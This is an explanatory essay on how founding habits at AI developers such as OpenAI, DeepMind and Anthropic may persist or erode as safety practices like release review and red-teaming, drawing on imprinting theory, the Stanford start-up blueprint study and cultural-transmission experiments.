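# How early habits at AI developers become lasting safety practice

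## What imprinting, path dependence and safety practice mean

AI developers are companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models. Several of them began as teams of a few dozen people and now employ thousands. Imagine one such team in its first year, with a new model nearly ready. On Thursday the people who built it meet with two colleagues who have spent the week trying to make it misbehave. They read the worst outputs together, and anyone there can hold the launch. They don't write this arrangement down because they were all present when it started. What remains of the Thursday meeting eight years later, when the company has several thousand staff, outside shareholders and a launch schedule?

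Imprinting and path dependence are two explanations from research on organizations for why some early arrangements last. Scholars developed them largely by studying older industries, including banking and manufacturing. No published study appears to test imprinting on AI developers, so applying the theory to these companies is inference. The time spans also differ greatly, since the classic cases of imprinting run over generations and the oldest of the leading AI developers dates from 2010.

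### Imprinting

The term "imprinting" comes from biology. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz described how goslings follow the first moving thing they see after hatching, even a man, and stay attached to it. In a 1965 essay, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described something similar in organizations, though he did not call it imprinting. He observed that founders can use only the sources of capital, laws, workers' skills and methods of supervision available at the time. Organizations of one type therefore tend to appear in bursts, when the means to build them become available. These organizations resemble one another, and they stay alike even after the conditions that shaped them have changed.

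One of his examples is the urban building trade, which has specialized craftsmen, subcontractors who each do a single craft, craft unions and a separate contract for every building. This arrangement took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution. Builders still worked in much the same way in the mid-twentieth century, long after factories had reorganized most other production.

Stinchcombe did not think such survival was always irrational. An old form may last because it still works well, because people have come to value it for itself, or because nothing better competes with it. If a release meeting survives because it is still the best way to catch dangerous models, its present usefulness explains its survival, and imprinting adds little.

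In 2013 the management scholars Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed research on imprinting and defined it in three parts. An organization passes through a sensitive period, a short time of transition in which it is unusually easy to shape. During that period it takes on characteristics that reflect prominent features of its surroundings. It then keeps those characteristics even when the surroundings change considerably. The last part matters because, if a company publishes its research when every competitor does the same, observers cannot tell whether the habit comes from its founding until the competitors stop and they see whether the company continues.

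A company's surroundings shape it partly through its founders, who arrive with a blueprint, or working idea, of whom to hire, what keeps staff at the company and how to control the work. This imprint may affect only part of the company. Marquis and Tilcsik distinguish imprints on industries, single organizations, individual people and an organization's building blocks, such as its jobs and routines. A procedure for releasing models is a building block, so it could survive after the rest of the company has changed beyond recognition, or disappear while staff are still proud of the company's origins.

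Marquis and Tilcsik also argue that an organization can have several sensitive periods, whereas a gosling has only one, soon after hatching. A merger or a stock-market listing can start a new period in an organization, because old arrangements stop working, staff are unsure what the new owners or regulators expect, and managers look for models to copy. Founding therefore determines less than the biological metaphor suggests, and a good founding practice is less secure, because the next transition may overwrite it.

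If sensitive periods can recur, imprinting can explain either stability or change after the fact without predicting which will occur. Anyone who looks hard enough at a company's history will find some upheaval shortly before any change, and can then count stability as proof of the old imprint and change as proof of a new one. Researchers can avoid this problem by saying in advance which transitions count and what they would expect to see after each one if the early imprint were still at work.

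### Path dependence

Path dependence is a process in which feedback amplifies early events until alternatives become hard to adopt. In its late stage, called lock-in, a practice continues even if a better one is available. The feedback often comes from success, since each good result gives people a reason to repeat whatever seemed to produce it.

Imprinting and path dependence both trace the present to early history, but Marquis and Tilcsik separate them by how each begins, how long it takes and what happens afterwards. An imaginary AI developer might publish its research in full because its founders came from universities at a time when AI researchers expected to publish everything. It might also test each new model on 300 questions that an engineer happened to have on a laptop the night before the first launch. The question set is an accident, whereas the publishing reflects prominent conditions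 of the founding years, so a rival founded in the same year by the same sort of people would probably publish too.

The two habits also took hold at different speeds. Open publishing became standard within months, while the founders were hiring their first colleagues and telling them what to expect. The question set took hold through a long series of small events: staff needed to compare the second model with the first, a team built a dashboard around the scores, and customers began to ask for them. Open publishing then stayed as it was, while the question set became more dominant with every use. After ten models, switching to a different test would have meant giving up comparisons with all ten.

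| | Imprinting | Path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| How it begins | Prominent conditions of the time | Often a chance event |
| How long it takes | A short sensitive period | A long chain of events |
| What follows | Stability | Growing dominance over alternatives |

Imprinting and path dependence require different evidence. To show an imprint, a researcher would look for a feature that companies founded in the same years share and younger companies lack. To show path dependence, the researcher would follow one practice through time and check whether it became harder to abandon. Both processes can shape the same practice. A company may take the first version of a release procedure from its founding environment, and repeated success may then make that procedure harder to change, in which case there would be no point in arguing over which theory is correct.

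### Why imprints last

Marquis and Tilcsik give inertia and institutionalization as the two reasons an imprint lasts after the conditions that created it have gone. Inertia is an organization's tendency to continue as it is because changing is harder than carrying on. A procedure can last even if nobody thinks highly of it, because staff have learned it, engineers have built tools for it, someone's job and budget depend on it, and outsiders rely on its results.

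Institutionalization is the process by which people come to treat a way of working as right in itself. New recruits learn it as the way the company does things, and dropping it would feel to them like a betrayal, not just an inconvenience.

Inertia and institutionalization probably protect a safety practice differently, though this is an inference and nobody has measured it in AI developers. Inertia fails when keeping the practice becomes harder than dropping it, and a launch race can cause that in a week. An institutionalized practice has people who will defend it even at some disadvantage to themselves. But they may be defending only the ceremony, since staff can be sincerely attached to a Thursday meeting where they no longer decide anything.

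### What makes a safety practice, and how to tell whether it survives

The Thursday meeting combines several things that people commonly call habits. Strictly, a habit is one person's tendency to act the same way in a familiar situation without deliberating. The engineer who always rereads the worst outputs before going home has a habit, and the company loses it when she leaves. A routine is a recurring pattern of action that several people carry out together, each relying on the others to do their part. It can survive the loss of any one of them. A written rule states what people must do, whoever they are. It can remain after everyone who understood the reason for it has left, though people may not read it.

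A safety practice is a way of working, made up of any mixture of these, that an organization repeats to keep its systems from causing harm. Three of them matter most in what follows.

Release review is how an AI developer decides whether, when and under what limits to make a model available. The Thursday meeting is a small version, and a large company may spread the decision over several committees and a chief executive. Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt, by staff or outsiders, to find harmful or unsafe behavior in a model. It supplies much of the evidence for a release review, but red-teamers do not necessarily have a say in the decision. A publication norm is a company's settled expectation about which research, model details and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) it makes public. Publishing lets outsiders check a developer's claims but also copy its methods,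 so people who care about safety disagree about how open the norm should be.

Whether a safety practice has lasted depends on three things: the authority to decide, the evidence that reaches decision-makers before they decide, and the power to actually stop a launch by refusing it. The practice persists if all three remain, erodes if they weaken while its name stays the same, and adapts if its form changes but the protection remains.

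The imaginary company's safety practice has eroded if it still holds its Thursday meeting, but managers now announce the launch date a month before the meeting, testers get two days instead of a week, and objections go into the minutes as comments. This is erosion even if everyone still attends. Suppose instead that the company abolishes the meeting because forty people cannot discuss a dozen products a week, and replaces it with an independent testing team, a written risk report and a named executive who must sign off on every launch. The practice has adapted if the executive sometimes refuses to sign and those refusals hold.

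Managers who weaken a review will usually describe the change as adaptation, and some will believe it. Outsiders can look for cases where the review delayed or changed a launch the company wanted. An unbroken record of approvals is weak evidence, because a company could have one either because its models were all safe enough or because its reviewers had stopped objecting.

The standard for adequate testing also changes with the model. A week of testing may have been ample for a model that only answered questions but far too little for one that runs software on its own for a day. The evidence therefore has to be as informative about the current model as it was about earlier ones. A procedure that stays the same while models grow more capable gives less protection each year, so by this standard it has eroded.

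None of these terms implies that early habits are good. A habit of releasing every Friday and fixing the problems on Monday can shape later practice as much as a careful one.

### Five AI developers and their owners

The table shows when five leading AI developers were founded and who owned them at the start of December 2026. Two of the five are public benefit corporations, which are legally required to weigh a stated public mission alongside profit.

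| AI developer | Founded | Present ownership |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015, as a nonprofit | Public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Stakes in October 2025: Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, staff and other investors 47% |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind; Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain in 2023 | Part of Alphabet, Google's listed parent company |
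| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation, on the Nasdaq exchange since November 19, 2026. Co-founders hold 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most directors |
| Meta's AI groups | 2013 (the research group FAIR) and 2025 (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | Divisions of Meta, a listed company in which Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| xAI | 2023 | Part of SpaceX since February 2026, under the name SpaceXAI since July. SpaceX is a listed company under Elon Musk's control |

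All five have been through at least one transition since their founding that could qualify as a sensitive period. OpenAI's is the best documented. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned it into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The chair of OpenAI's board wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the reorganization followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and that OpenAI made several changes as a result. Outsiders could shape the company during those months far more than seems likely in an ordinary year, as one would expect of a transition under the theory.

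The reorganization kept the Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the Foundation, and OpenAI says it still oversees safety practices across the whole group. Its chair has no vote on the company's own board. The decision right formally survived, but the incentives around it are less simple because the Foundation now owns ordinary shares. Taylor presents it as an advantage that these shares gain value as the company succeeds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* gives the value of the holding at the end of 2025. The Foundation may still stop a launch, but doing so could now reduce the value of its own holding. Microsoft's share has hardly changed since the reorganization. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* cites a figure of 27% from Microsoft's report for the 2026 fiscal year.

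Anthropic's transition is only weeks old. In November it sold about $91.6 billion of shares to the public and another $26 billion to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). The new shareholders have little formal control. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), citing the prospectus, reports that the seven co-founders keep their majority through one special share. That majority applies to general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and can block some company decisions. These arrangements protect the founders' choices from a shareholder vote, but they protect less against pressure from the share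 price or from staff who own stock.

xAI has had the most eventful year. Lange (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*, dates SpaceX's purchase to February 2, 2026, and Musk said in May that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company. SpaceX itself went public in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Musk holds 84% of its votes, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in late November, and SpaceX is now negotiating a merger with Tesla that Musk wants to complete before the new year. It would be xAI's third transition in eleven months.

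## Where a company's first habits come from

A founder's blueprint starts to matter with the first hire. The fullest evidence on what happens to it later comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from 1994 to 2001. None of the firms built anything like a modern AI model, and the researchers were studying employment, not safety. But they asked founders what sort of company they had meant to build, and then recorded which companies failed.

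### The Stanford firms and their blueprints

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that they found the firms mostly through commercial directories. They looked for companies in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology that had at least ten employees and were no more than about ten years old. They approached 376, and 173 took part. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit.

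Interviewers started with the chief executive, who named the founder best able to describe the company's origins. They asked that founder whether they had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start, and asked the chief executive the same question about the present. Two researchers then read the transcripts separately and sorted the answers by what attached employees to the company, how it selected recruits, and how it controlled work. Employees could be attached by a bond with the company itself (which the researchers called love), interesting work, or money. Founders could select recruits for their skills for the task at hand, their long-term potential, or their fit with the people already there. They could control work through colleagues and a shared culture, the standards that professionals bring with them, formal procedures, or personal oversight of everything.

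These options allow 36 combinations, but more than half of the founders described one of five. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) draws on both interviews for 156 firms, and the last two columns of the table give the counts for those firms.

| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Control | Founders | Later chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
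| Engineering | Work | Skills | Colleagues and culture | 49 | 37 |
| Star | Work | Potential | Professional standards | 13 | 7 |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Colleagues and culture | 11 | 10 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 | 26 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 | 5 |
| None of these | Any other combination | | | 70 | 71 |

The figure in the engineering row is probably too high. When a founder would not say which option mattered most, the researchers entered work, skills and colleagues by default, and those three answers make an engineering blueprint. The types also changed as the project grew. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) had found four in the first 100 firms, including one called the factory. Still, the types reflected real differences between firms, because in that first group the founder's blueprint helped to predict which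 personnel policies a firm adopted later and how soon it hired a full-time personnel manager.

Hannan and colleagues report that the founder and later chief executive held the same type of blueprint in 94 of the 156 firms, or 60%, yet they also count about half of the firms as having changed. The figures differ because the bottom row of the table groups all the unlisted combinations together, so a firm that swaps one for another has changed its blueprint but stays in the same row. Of the 94 firms, 46 kept one of the five named types and 48 started and finished in the bottom row. The paper's other counts put the number of changed firms at 75. Since 62 firms moved from one row to another, the remaining 13 must have changed within the bottom row. That leaves 81 firms, or 52%, with the blueprint they started with, though the paper does not do this calculation.

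That is a middling result for imprinting, and it looks weaker after accounting for who was in charge. Among the 60 firms that had hired an outside chief executive, only 18 kept the blueprint. Among the 96 that had not, 63 kept it, but in many of those the founder still ran the company and so answered both questions. Much of the apparent lasting imprint may simply reflect the founder's continued presence.

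Culture seems steadier at larger companies. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues used one of the largest datasets on corporate culture and found that firms with strong or weak cultures tended to stay that way for the next decade. They trace most of the variation in culture to lasting differences between firms, which they interpret as imprints from around the founding. These differences could also come from something else that rarely changes, such as a firm's industry or location.

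### What it cost to change

Hannan and colleagues followed 154 firms until June 2001, and 28 failed. They counted a firm as failed if it closed, vanished without trace, or sold itself in a deal that observers described as a failure. Among firms still operating, those that had changed their blueprint were roughly three times as likely to fail in a given month as those that had changed neither blueprint nor leader. Hiring an outside chief executive made little difference to this risk, whether or not the firm had also changed its blueprint.

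Changing the blueprint had no clear effect on whether a firm went public, but it did seem to slow growth afterwards. Among 42 firms that went public, the market value of those that had changed only the blueprint grew about 5% a month more slowly. Compounded over 36 months, that difference would make a firm with a stable blueprint worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that had changed it. Rigoglioso (2007), summarizing the work for Stanford's business school, presents this gap as a finding, but it is calculated from the monthly estimate.

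The contrast between blueprints and chief executives is uncertain because only 18 firms hired an outsider and kept the blueprint. The published coefficients imply a 95% range for the effect of an outsider alone of about one-sixth to nearly five times the normal hazard, so an outside chief executive could be as dangerous as a new blueprint. For a change of blueprint alone, the range is from slightly above the normal hazard to about nine times it. Changing the blueprint was probably risky, but the estimate of three times the normal hazard is rough.

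Firms may also have been in trouble before they changed their blueprints. Hannan told Rigoglioso that start-ups sometimes moved to tighter controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short, and a shortage of money can make a firm fail whatever its blueprint. He and his colleagues looked for such hidden causes but found nothing that predicted which firms would change, apart from industry, revenue and age, which they had already allowed for. They admit that this does not completely rule out a hidden cause.

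A new blueprint could do harm by driving people out. Among the 101 firms that supplied usable figures, Baron and colleagues found that staff turnover was higher where the blueprint had changed, and higher still where more of its dimensions had changed. Turnover was also higher in firms with a new chief executive, but that link largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for blueprint changes.

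The people who left seem to have been disproportionately long-serving staff. Baron and colleagues had no records of who left, so they compared how long the remaining staff had been there. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with six months' service or less was about five percentage points higher, and the share with five years or more was between four and five points lower. Total turnover alone did not explain the pattern. Baron and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the evidence is indirect. If the same thing happens at AI developers, a company that changes how it controls work would tend to lose the people who remember why a weekly meeting could stop a launch.

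### How far the Stanford results reach

The founders were describing intentions from years earlier, and people tend to remember such intentions as neater than they were. The researchers reply that the founder's remembered blueprint predicted how many managers and administrators the firm employed at the time of the visit, whereas the current chief executive's blueprint did not. If people had been adjusting their accounts to fit the company as it then was, the chief executive's answers should have matched it better. Some founders also admitted that their first ideas had been naive.

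The reply is good but does not settle the matter. A founder who sees a large administrative staff may come to believe that he always wanted an orderly company, while a new chief executive may talk mostly about what she hopes to change. Together, these two tendencies would produce the same pattern. Documents from a company's founding are better evidence than memory, and AI developers have left a fair number, including launch announcements and emails that later came out in court.

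The sample also excludes firms that failed before reaching ten employees, so the study cannot show what happens to founders who change their minds in the first few months, when doing so may be easiest.

Control is the part of a company's blueprint most relevant to safety practice. When colleagues talk each other out of a launch in a meeting, control comes from colleagues and culture, while a written risk report signed by a named executive is a formal procedure. An AI developer that outgrows the meeting and adopts the report has changed its blueprint in the same way as the 12 of 49 engineering firms that became bureaucracies. If the Stanford results apply to AI developers, the change could unsettle the company even when the new procedure is safer.

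Hannan told Rigoglioso that formal control works better as a company grows, but that switching to it from a star or commitment blueprint is dangerous. The evidence for that warning is slight, because only one of the 156 firms moved from star to bureaucracy and none moved from commitment. The warning also concerns business success rather than safety, and a company can drop its release review and still prosper.

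### What founders bring from their old employers

In *The Company They Keep*, Burton (2001) used the same interviews to study where the blueprints came from. A founder's industry was strongly related to the choice of blueprint. The engineering blueprint was the most common in electronics, while 11 of the 26 medical and research firms began with the star blueprint, which resembles the universities that supplied much of their staff. Founding teams with more experience in senior management, finance or sales departed further from their industry's norm, and larger teams stayed closer to it. Having a venture capitalist as an important early partner made no significant difference, although that analysis left out 54 firms with missing answers.

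Some founders had hardly thought about what kind of company to build. One told the interviewers that a start-up in survival mode is "like a platoon, it's not an army". Others had thought hard about it because they disliked the firms they had worked for, and they set out to build the opposite. Founders can therefore either copy a previous employer's habits or reject them, so it is useful to ask which habits they tend to copy.

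Two studies of Silicon Valley law firms partly explain where a company's first habits come from. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips 2002) used records from 1946 to 1996 to trace where the founders of law firms had worked before. It called the old firm the parent and the new one its offspring. Offspring were less likely to fail than new firms without a parent, while the parents became more likely to fail. The effects depended on how senior the departing lawyer had been and how long ago the lawyer had left. Offspring did worse if the parent was itself failing, if the founders came from several parents, or if the founder had been a senior partner in a large firm.

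Survival is a poor test of whether habits moved, however, because lawyers also take clients and contacts with them. Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, looked instead at whether the new firm promoted women. Founders were more likely to promote women if their old firms had a long history of women as leaders, and less likely if those firms had kept women in junior posts. The resemblance was stronger when the founder had been a junior lawyer and when the new firm organized its work like the old one.

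Phillips suggests that founders do some of this copying without realizing it. A founder may adopt a former employer's generous leave policy without noticing that the firm passed over the women who used it. Phillips did not observe particular routines moving from firm to firm, so the mechanism remains a guess. If it is right, it is a concern for safety, because a founder who copies a former employer's testing schedule may unknowingly copy the gaps in its testing too.

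Recent work extends the idea to start-ups in general. Ahn and Greve (2025), in *Cultural Spawning*, argue that new ventures take over elements of the culture their founder left, to a degree that depends on the founder and the old employer's culture. *Falling Not Far from the Tree* measures how far start-ups inherit practices from this parent firm, using a survey combined with register data. The effect was real but modest, with a start-up's practices overlapping almost 10% more with its parent's than with those of other established firms. In about 70% of comparisons with unrelated firms, the resemblance was weaker than the average between start-up and parent. Practices moved most easily when they were clearly defined and useful to a start-up, and when people could readily trace effects to them.

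Among AI developers, a method for training a model is probably easier to pass from one company to another than a willingness to cancel a launch, which is much harder to write down and has benefits that are invisible when it works.

### DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015

Nobody appears to have used the Stanford method to classify AI developers, so any match between a developer and one of the five types is a judgment based on the public record.

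Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had designed video games before earning a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Suleyman had helped start a telephone counseling service for young Muslims. They hired mainly university-trained researchers and gave them long-term problems, such as learning to play many different games with one program. This looks like a star blueprint, with interesting work, recruits chosen for their potential and the professional standards of academic science.

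Concern about the dangers of AI was present at DeepMind from the start. Shane Legg, one of its founders, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. Some of the company's investors shared the concern, including Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. Peter Thiel's venture fund also invested. But few investors in 2010 would pay for years of research without a product, and in 2014 the founders sold the company to Google. They asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use as part of the deal, so DeepMind's early protection against misuse consisted of promises from a much larger owner.

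OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly in response to that sale. In May of that year, Sam Altman had written to Musk that if somebody was going to build such AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both men also feared the technology itself, and Altman had said publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The two became OpenAI's co-chairs. Greg Brockman came from the payments company Stripe to run engineering, and Ilya Sutskever came from Google to direct research. Several of the first researchers had recently finished doctorates.

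Donors including Musk, Altman and Thiel pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, which later said it had received about $130 million in donations. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised research free from any need to make a financial return and encouraged staff to publish. Fear of Google's control had led its founders to create a nonprofit that meant to share its work, whereas DeepMind's founders had accepted a corporate owner and tried to bind it by contract.

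OpenAI's first habits may have come as much from the field as from its founders' intentions. Ahn proposes in *Agreeing to Be Different* that co-founders whose previous employers had very different cultures tend to settle on whatever their industry already takes for granted, especially if they have similar power. OpenAI's founders came from a payments company, a start-up investor, Google and several universities. AI researchers in 2015 took it for granted that good researchers publish their work. Openness suited OpenAI's mission, but it was also the easiest thing for the founders to agree on and the easiest way to recruit.

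### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016 to work on safety and rose to vice president of research. His sister Daniela became vice president of safety and policy. In 2019, with its new for-profit subsidiary in place, OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft. In June 2020 it began to sell access to GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. Dario Amodei had led much of the work on the model. At the end of December 2020, OpenAI announced that he was leaving and that several colleagues were going with him.

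Accounts of why they left differ somewhat. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) cites several former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of them also said that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that neither the Microsoft deal nor the sale of products was the reason, since he had helped commercialize GPT-3. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust. OpenAI's announcement is the only one of these accounts written at the time, though the company had good reason to be polite. In it, OpenAI said the departing employees planned a project with less product development and more research.

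The common element is distrust of the people in charge, more than any single decision they had made. This explanation is also the most flattering to the people who left. The evidence has the same weakness as the Stanford interviews, because much of the testimony comes from their side and was given years later.

Seven former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Nolan, most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. Tallinn led the first investment round, which raised $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and at the time a prominent effective altruist, led the next, which raised $580 million in 2022.

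When DeepMind was founded in 2010, there were too few safety researchers to staff a company, and only a handful of rich people wanted to fund one. By 2021 the people and the money existed, which made a company like Anthropic possible. This fits Stinchcombe's point that founders build with what their times make available. Anthropic hired people who already shared its mission, which resembles the commitment blueprint. No company of that type in the Stanford sample moved to formal control.

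Anthropic's founders most clearly copied OpenAI's technical program. Several of them had helped to show at OpenAI that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and Anthropic built large language models from the beginning. It also adopted the method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, which Amodei had helped to develop at OpenAI. Later it sold access to its models but kept the weights private, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. *Falling Not Far from the Tree* would predict that founders copy these practices, because they are all clearly defined and useful to a start-up.

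Anthropic's founders were reacting to OpenAI when they decided who would control their company. They had worked at OpenAI while a nonprofit board controlled a company with outside investors. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation from the start and kept control among people who had already worked together. The trust that now elects most of Anthropic's directors came later, so it wasn't a founding habit, but it addresses the same concern about who should be in charge.

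Other features fit neither heading. For example, Nolan notes that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. OpenAI had a safety team too, and some of Anthropic's founders had run it or worked closely with it. They seem to have built the new company around the part of OpenAI they knew best. Phillips makes a similar point about law firms, that the routines people take with them depend on the position they held. He also found that former junior lawyers reproduced their old firm more faithfully than former partners did. The Amodeis fit this pattern, since they had been vice presidents who could see the whole company and had strong opinions about what was wrong with it. But Anthropic is only one case, so it can't confirm either finding.

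His finding about parent firms doesn't fit OpenAI well, since OpenAI lost much of the leadership behind its most important model and then grew far larger. The difference may be that law partners can take their clients with them when they leave, whereas OpenAI kept its model, its customers and its agreement with Microsoft. Survival also doesn't measure the loss that matters most for safety, because a company can do very well after the people most likely to object to a launch have left.

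### Later companies from the same parent

Companies founded by former OpenAI staff differ in their approach to releasing models, which suggests that their founders did not mainly copy their old employer. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. This plan is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases successive models and improves the safeguards based on what it learns from their use.

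Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and went the other way. She and her colleagues promised to publish papers and code, and said that testing current models and watching how people use them teach useful lessons for later ones. She thus kept the idea behind iterative deployment and took up again the openness of OpenAI's first years. (Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, later founded xAI.)

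The founders' old jobs may explain part of the difference. Sutskever had been chief scientist, Murati had overseen the launch of ChatGPT, and the Amodeis had run research, safety and policy. Each new company somewhat resembles its founder's old department. But such a pattern is easy to find in hindsight among only three companies, and funding is another possible explanation. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of its founding and could afford to promise that it would sell nothing. Anthropic began with about an eighth of that much, and the models it wanted to study were becoming more expensive every year.

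## How a practice survives rapid hiring and departures

Anthropic's seven founders could base their first safety practices on what they remembered of OpenAI. The company now employs more than 5,000 people, according to Nolan, and nearly all of them joined after those practices began. A founder's habit becomes a lasting practice only if these later employees adopt it and pass it on before they leave.

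### Three ways a newcomer acquires a practice

A company can hire people who already follow the practice. If it recruits red-teamers from computer security, it gets people who expect systems to fail and enjoy finding the failures. Anthropic could rely on hiring this way in its early years, but the AI safety community is small, and a company that hires thousands of people also needs salespeople, lawyers and engineers who have never thought much about dangerous models.

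Newcomers can also learn from colleagues. They might sit in on a meeting where the team delays a launch by a week, and hear why. Nobody has to plan this, but it works only if enough experienced people are around and have time to explain.

A company can also attach the practice to a formal role, so that whoever holds the job has to carry it out. Zucker (1987) reviews theories of how practices become institutions and names two features they share. People experience the practice as a rule that exists outside themselves, and the practice is part of a formal structure that does not depend on particular people. An executive's duty to sign a risk report before every launch would have both features.

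A role may secure only part of the practice, though. Goodman and Dean (1982), in *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change*, argue that a practice can persist to different degrees. In their account, people first know how to do something, then do it, then come to like doing it, then agree that it is appropriate, and finally connect it with wider values. A job description can cover the first two steps, but the executive may still sign every report while thinking of the task as paperwork.

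### Experiments on groups whose members change

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested how well learning from colleagues works. They used an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People judging alone estimated the movement at about four inches. The experimenters formed groups of two to four, each including one to three confederates told to report 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgments, a newcomer replaced one member, and this continued for many rounds after the last confederate had left.

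The newcomers went along with the exaggeration and passed it on to people who had never met a confederate. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) report in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that clear traces of it remained for about four or five replacements after the last confederate left, and that judgments then drifted back to those of ordinary groups. In a group of four, everyone who had sat with a confederate is gone after three more, so the norm outlasted them by only about one or two replacements.

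This norm was false, and anyone could see that by looking at the light. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary tradition, so traditions that last must have some other value. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan later taught groups different strategies for a shared task and found that an effective one survived many replacements, while a more complicated alternative soon disappeared. A useful safety practice should therefore last longer than a false estimate, but a cumbersome one may not. The group also drifts toward what newcomers would do if left alone, which in a company that earns money from launches is probably to launch.

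Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment in 1977 and varied what participants believed about their situation. Some thought they were solving a problem with another person. Others heard that they were taking part in a model organization, which would carry on as its members came and went. In a third version, the longest-serving member of the organization also held the title of light operator. The exaggerated estimate passed to newcomers more faithfully in the organization than between individuals, and most faithfully when it came from the light operator. People in the third version were also the hardest to talk out of the estimate afterwards.

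A title and a few sentences of instruction were enough to produce this effect, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a safety practice part of a job. But the light operators were passing on a mistake, and a new head of testing could likewise inherit a schedule that is too short.

Neither of the earlier experiments gave people a reason to care about the answer. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues paid 278 students to solve word puzzles in groups of four. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member. Before each puzzle, the group had to agree on red or blue. A red puzzle paid each member 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but made the group wait one, two or three minutes afterwards, depending on the session.

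A puzzle took about a minute, so with a three-minute wait the modest red choice earned 60% more per minute than blue. All six groups in that condition strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With a two-minute wait, red earned only 20% more. Most groups still favoured it, but two of the six later shifted heavily to blue. Older members told newcomers what to choose, sometimes giving an accurate reason, sometimes a mistaken one and sometimes none.

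Restraint therefore became a stable tradition where its benefits were clear and an unstable one where they were hard to notice. Testing at an AI developer is probably closer to the unstable case, or even less stable, because its benefits are so hard to see.

Practices are more likely to last when people know the reasons for them, and records alone may not convey those reasons. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment in which successive pairs of players had to settle on one of two options. Pairs whose predecessors gave them advice and explained it formed conventions that held for long periods. Pairs who saw only a full history of earlier choices and payoffs kept fluctuating. An archive of past launch decisions may likewise be a poor substitute for a colleague who can explain them. But explanations lose detail as people repeat them. A text passed from memory along a chain of people gets shorter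 until only the gist remains. A team that needed five days of testing because the worst failure appeared on day four can easily end up remembering only that it tests before launch.

### A simulation of growth and turnover

The laboratory groups stayed the same size. In 1991 J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll published a computer simulation of organizations that also grow, which they later expanded into a book. Each simulated employee has a score for how well they fit the culture managers want. Recruits arrive with higher scores if the company is selective. Managers and colleagues then influence employees' scores, and newcomers are easier to influence than veterans. People who fit badly are more likely to leave.

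The simulated cultures tended to settle at a stable level while members came and went. Turnover need not even weaken a culture in this model, because it replaces people who never accepted the culture with recruits who are still open to influence. The pattern of influence also matters. In Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, all members influence one another, but some have more weight. When that weight depended on the cohort in which people had joined, the culture stayed stable even as turnover rose.

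Whether this helps safety depends on what managers want. A patient tester fits in well at a company whose leaders value delay, but if they start to value speed, she no longer fits and the same mechanism pushes her out. The simulation's results also depend on assumed rules, so they can show that a strong culture is compatible with high turnover, but not that any AI developer has such a culture.

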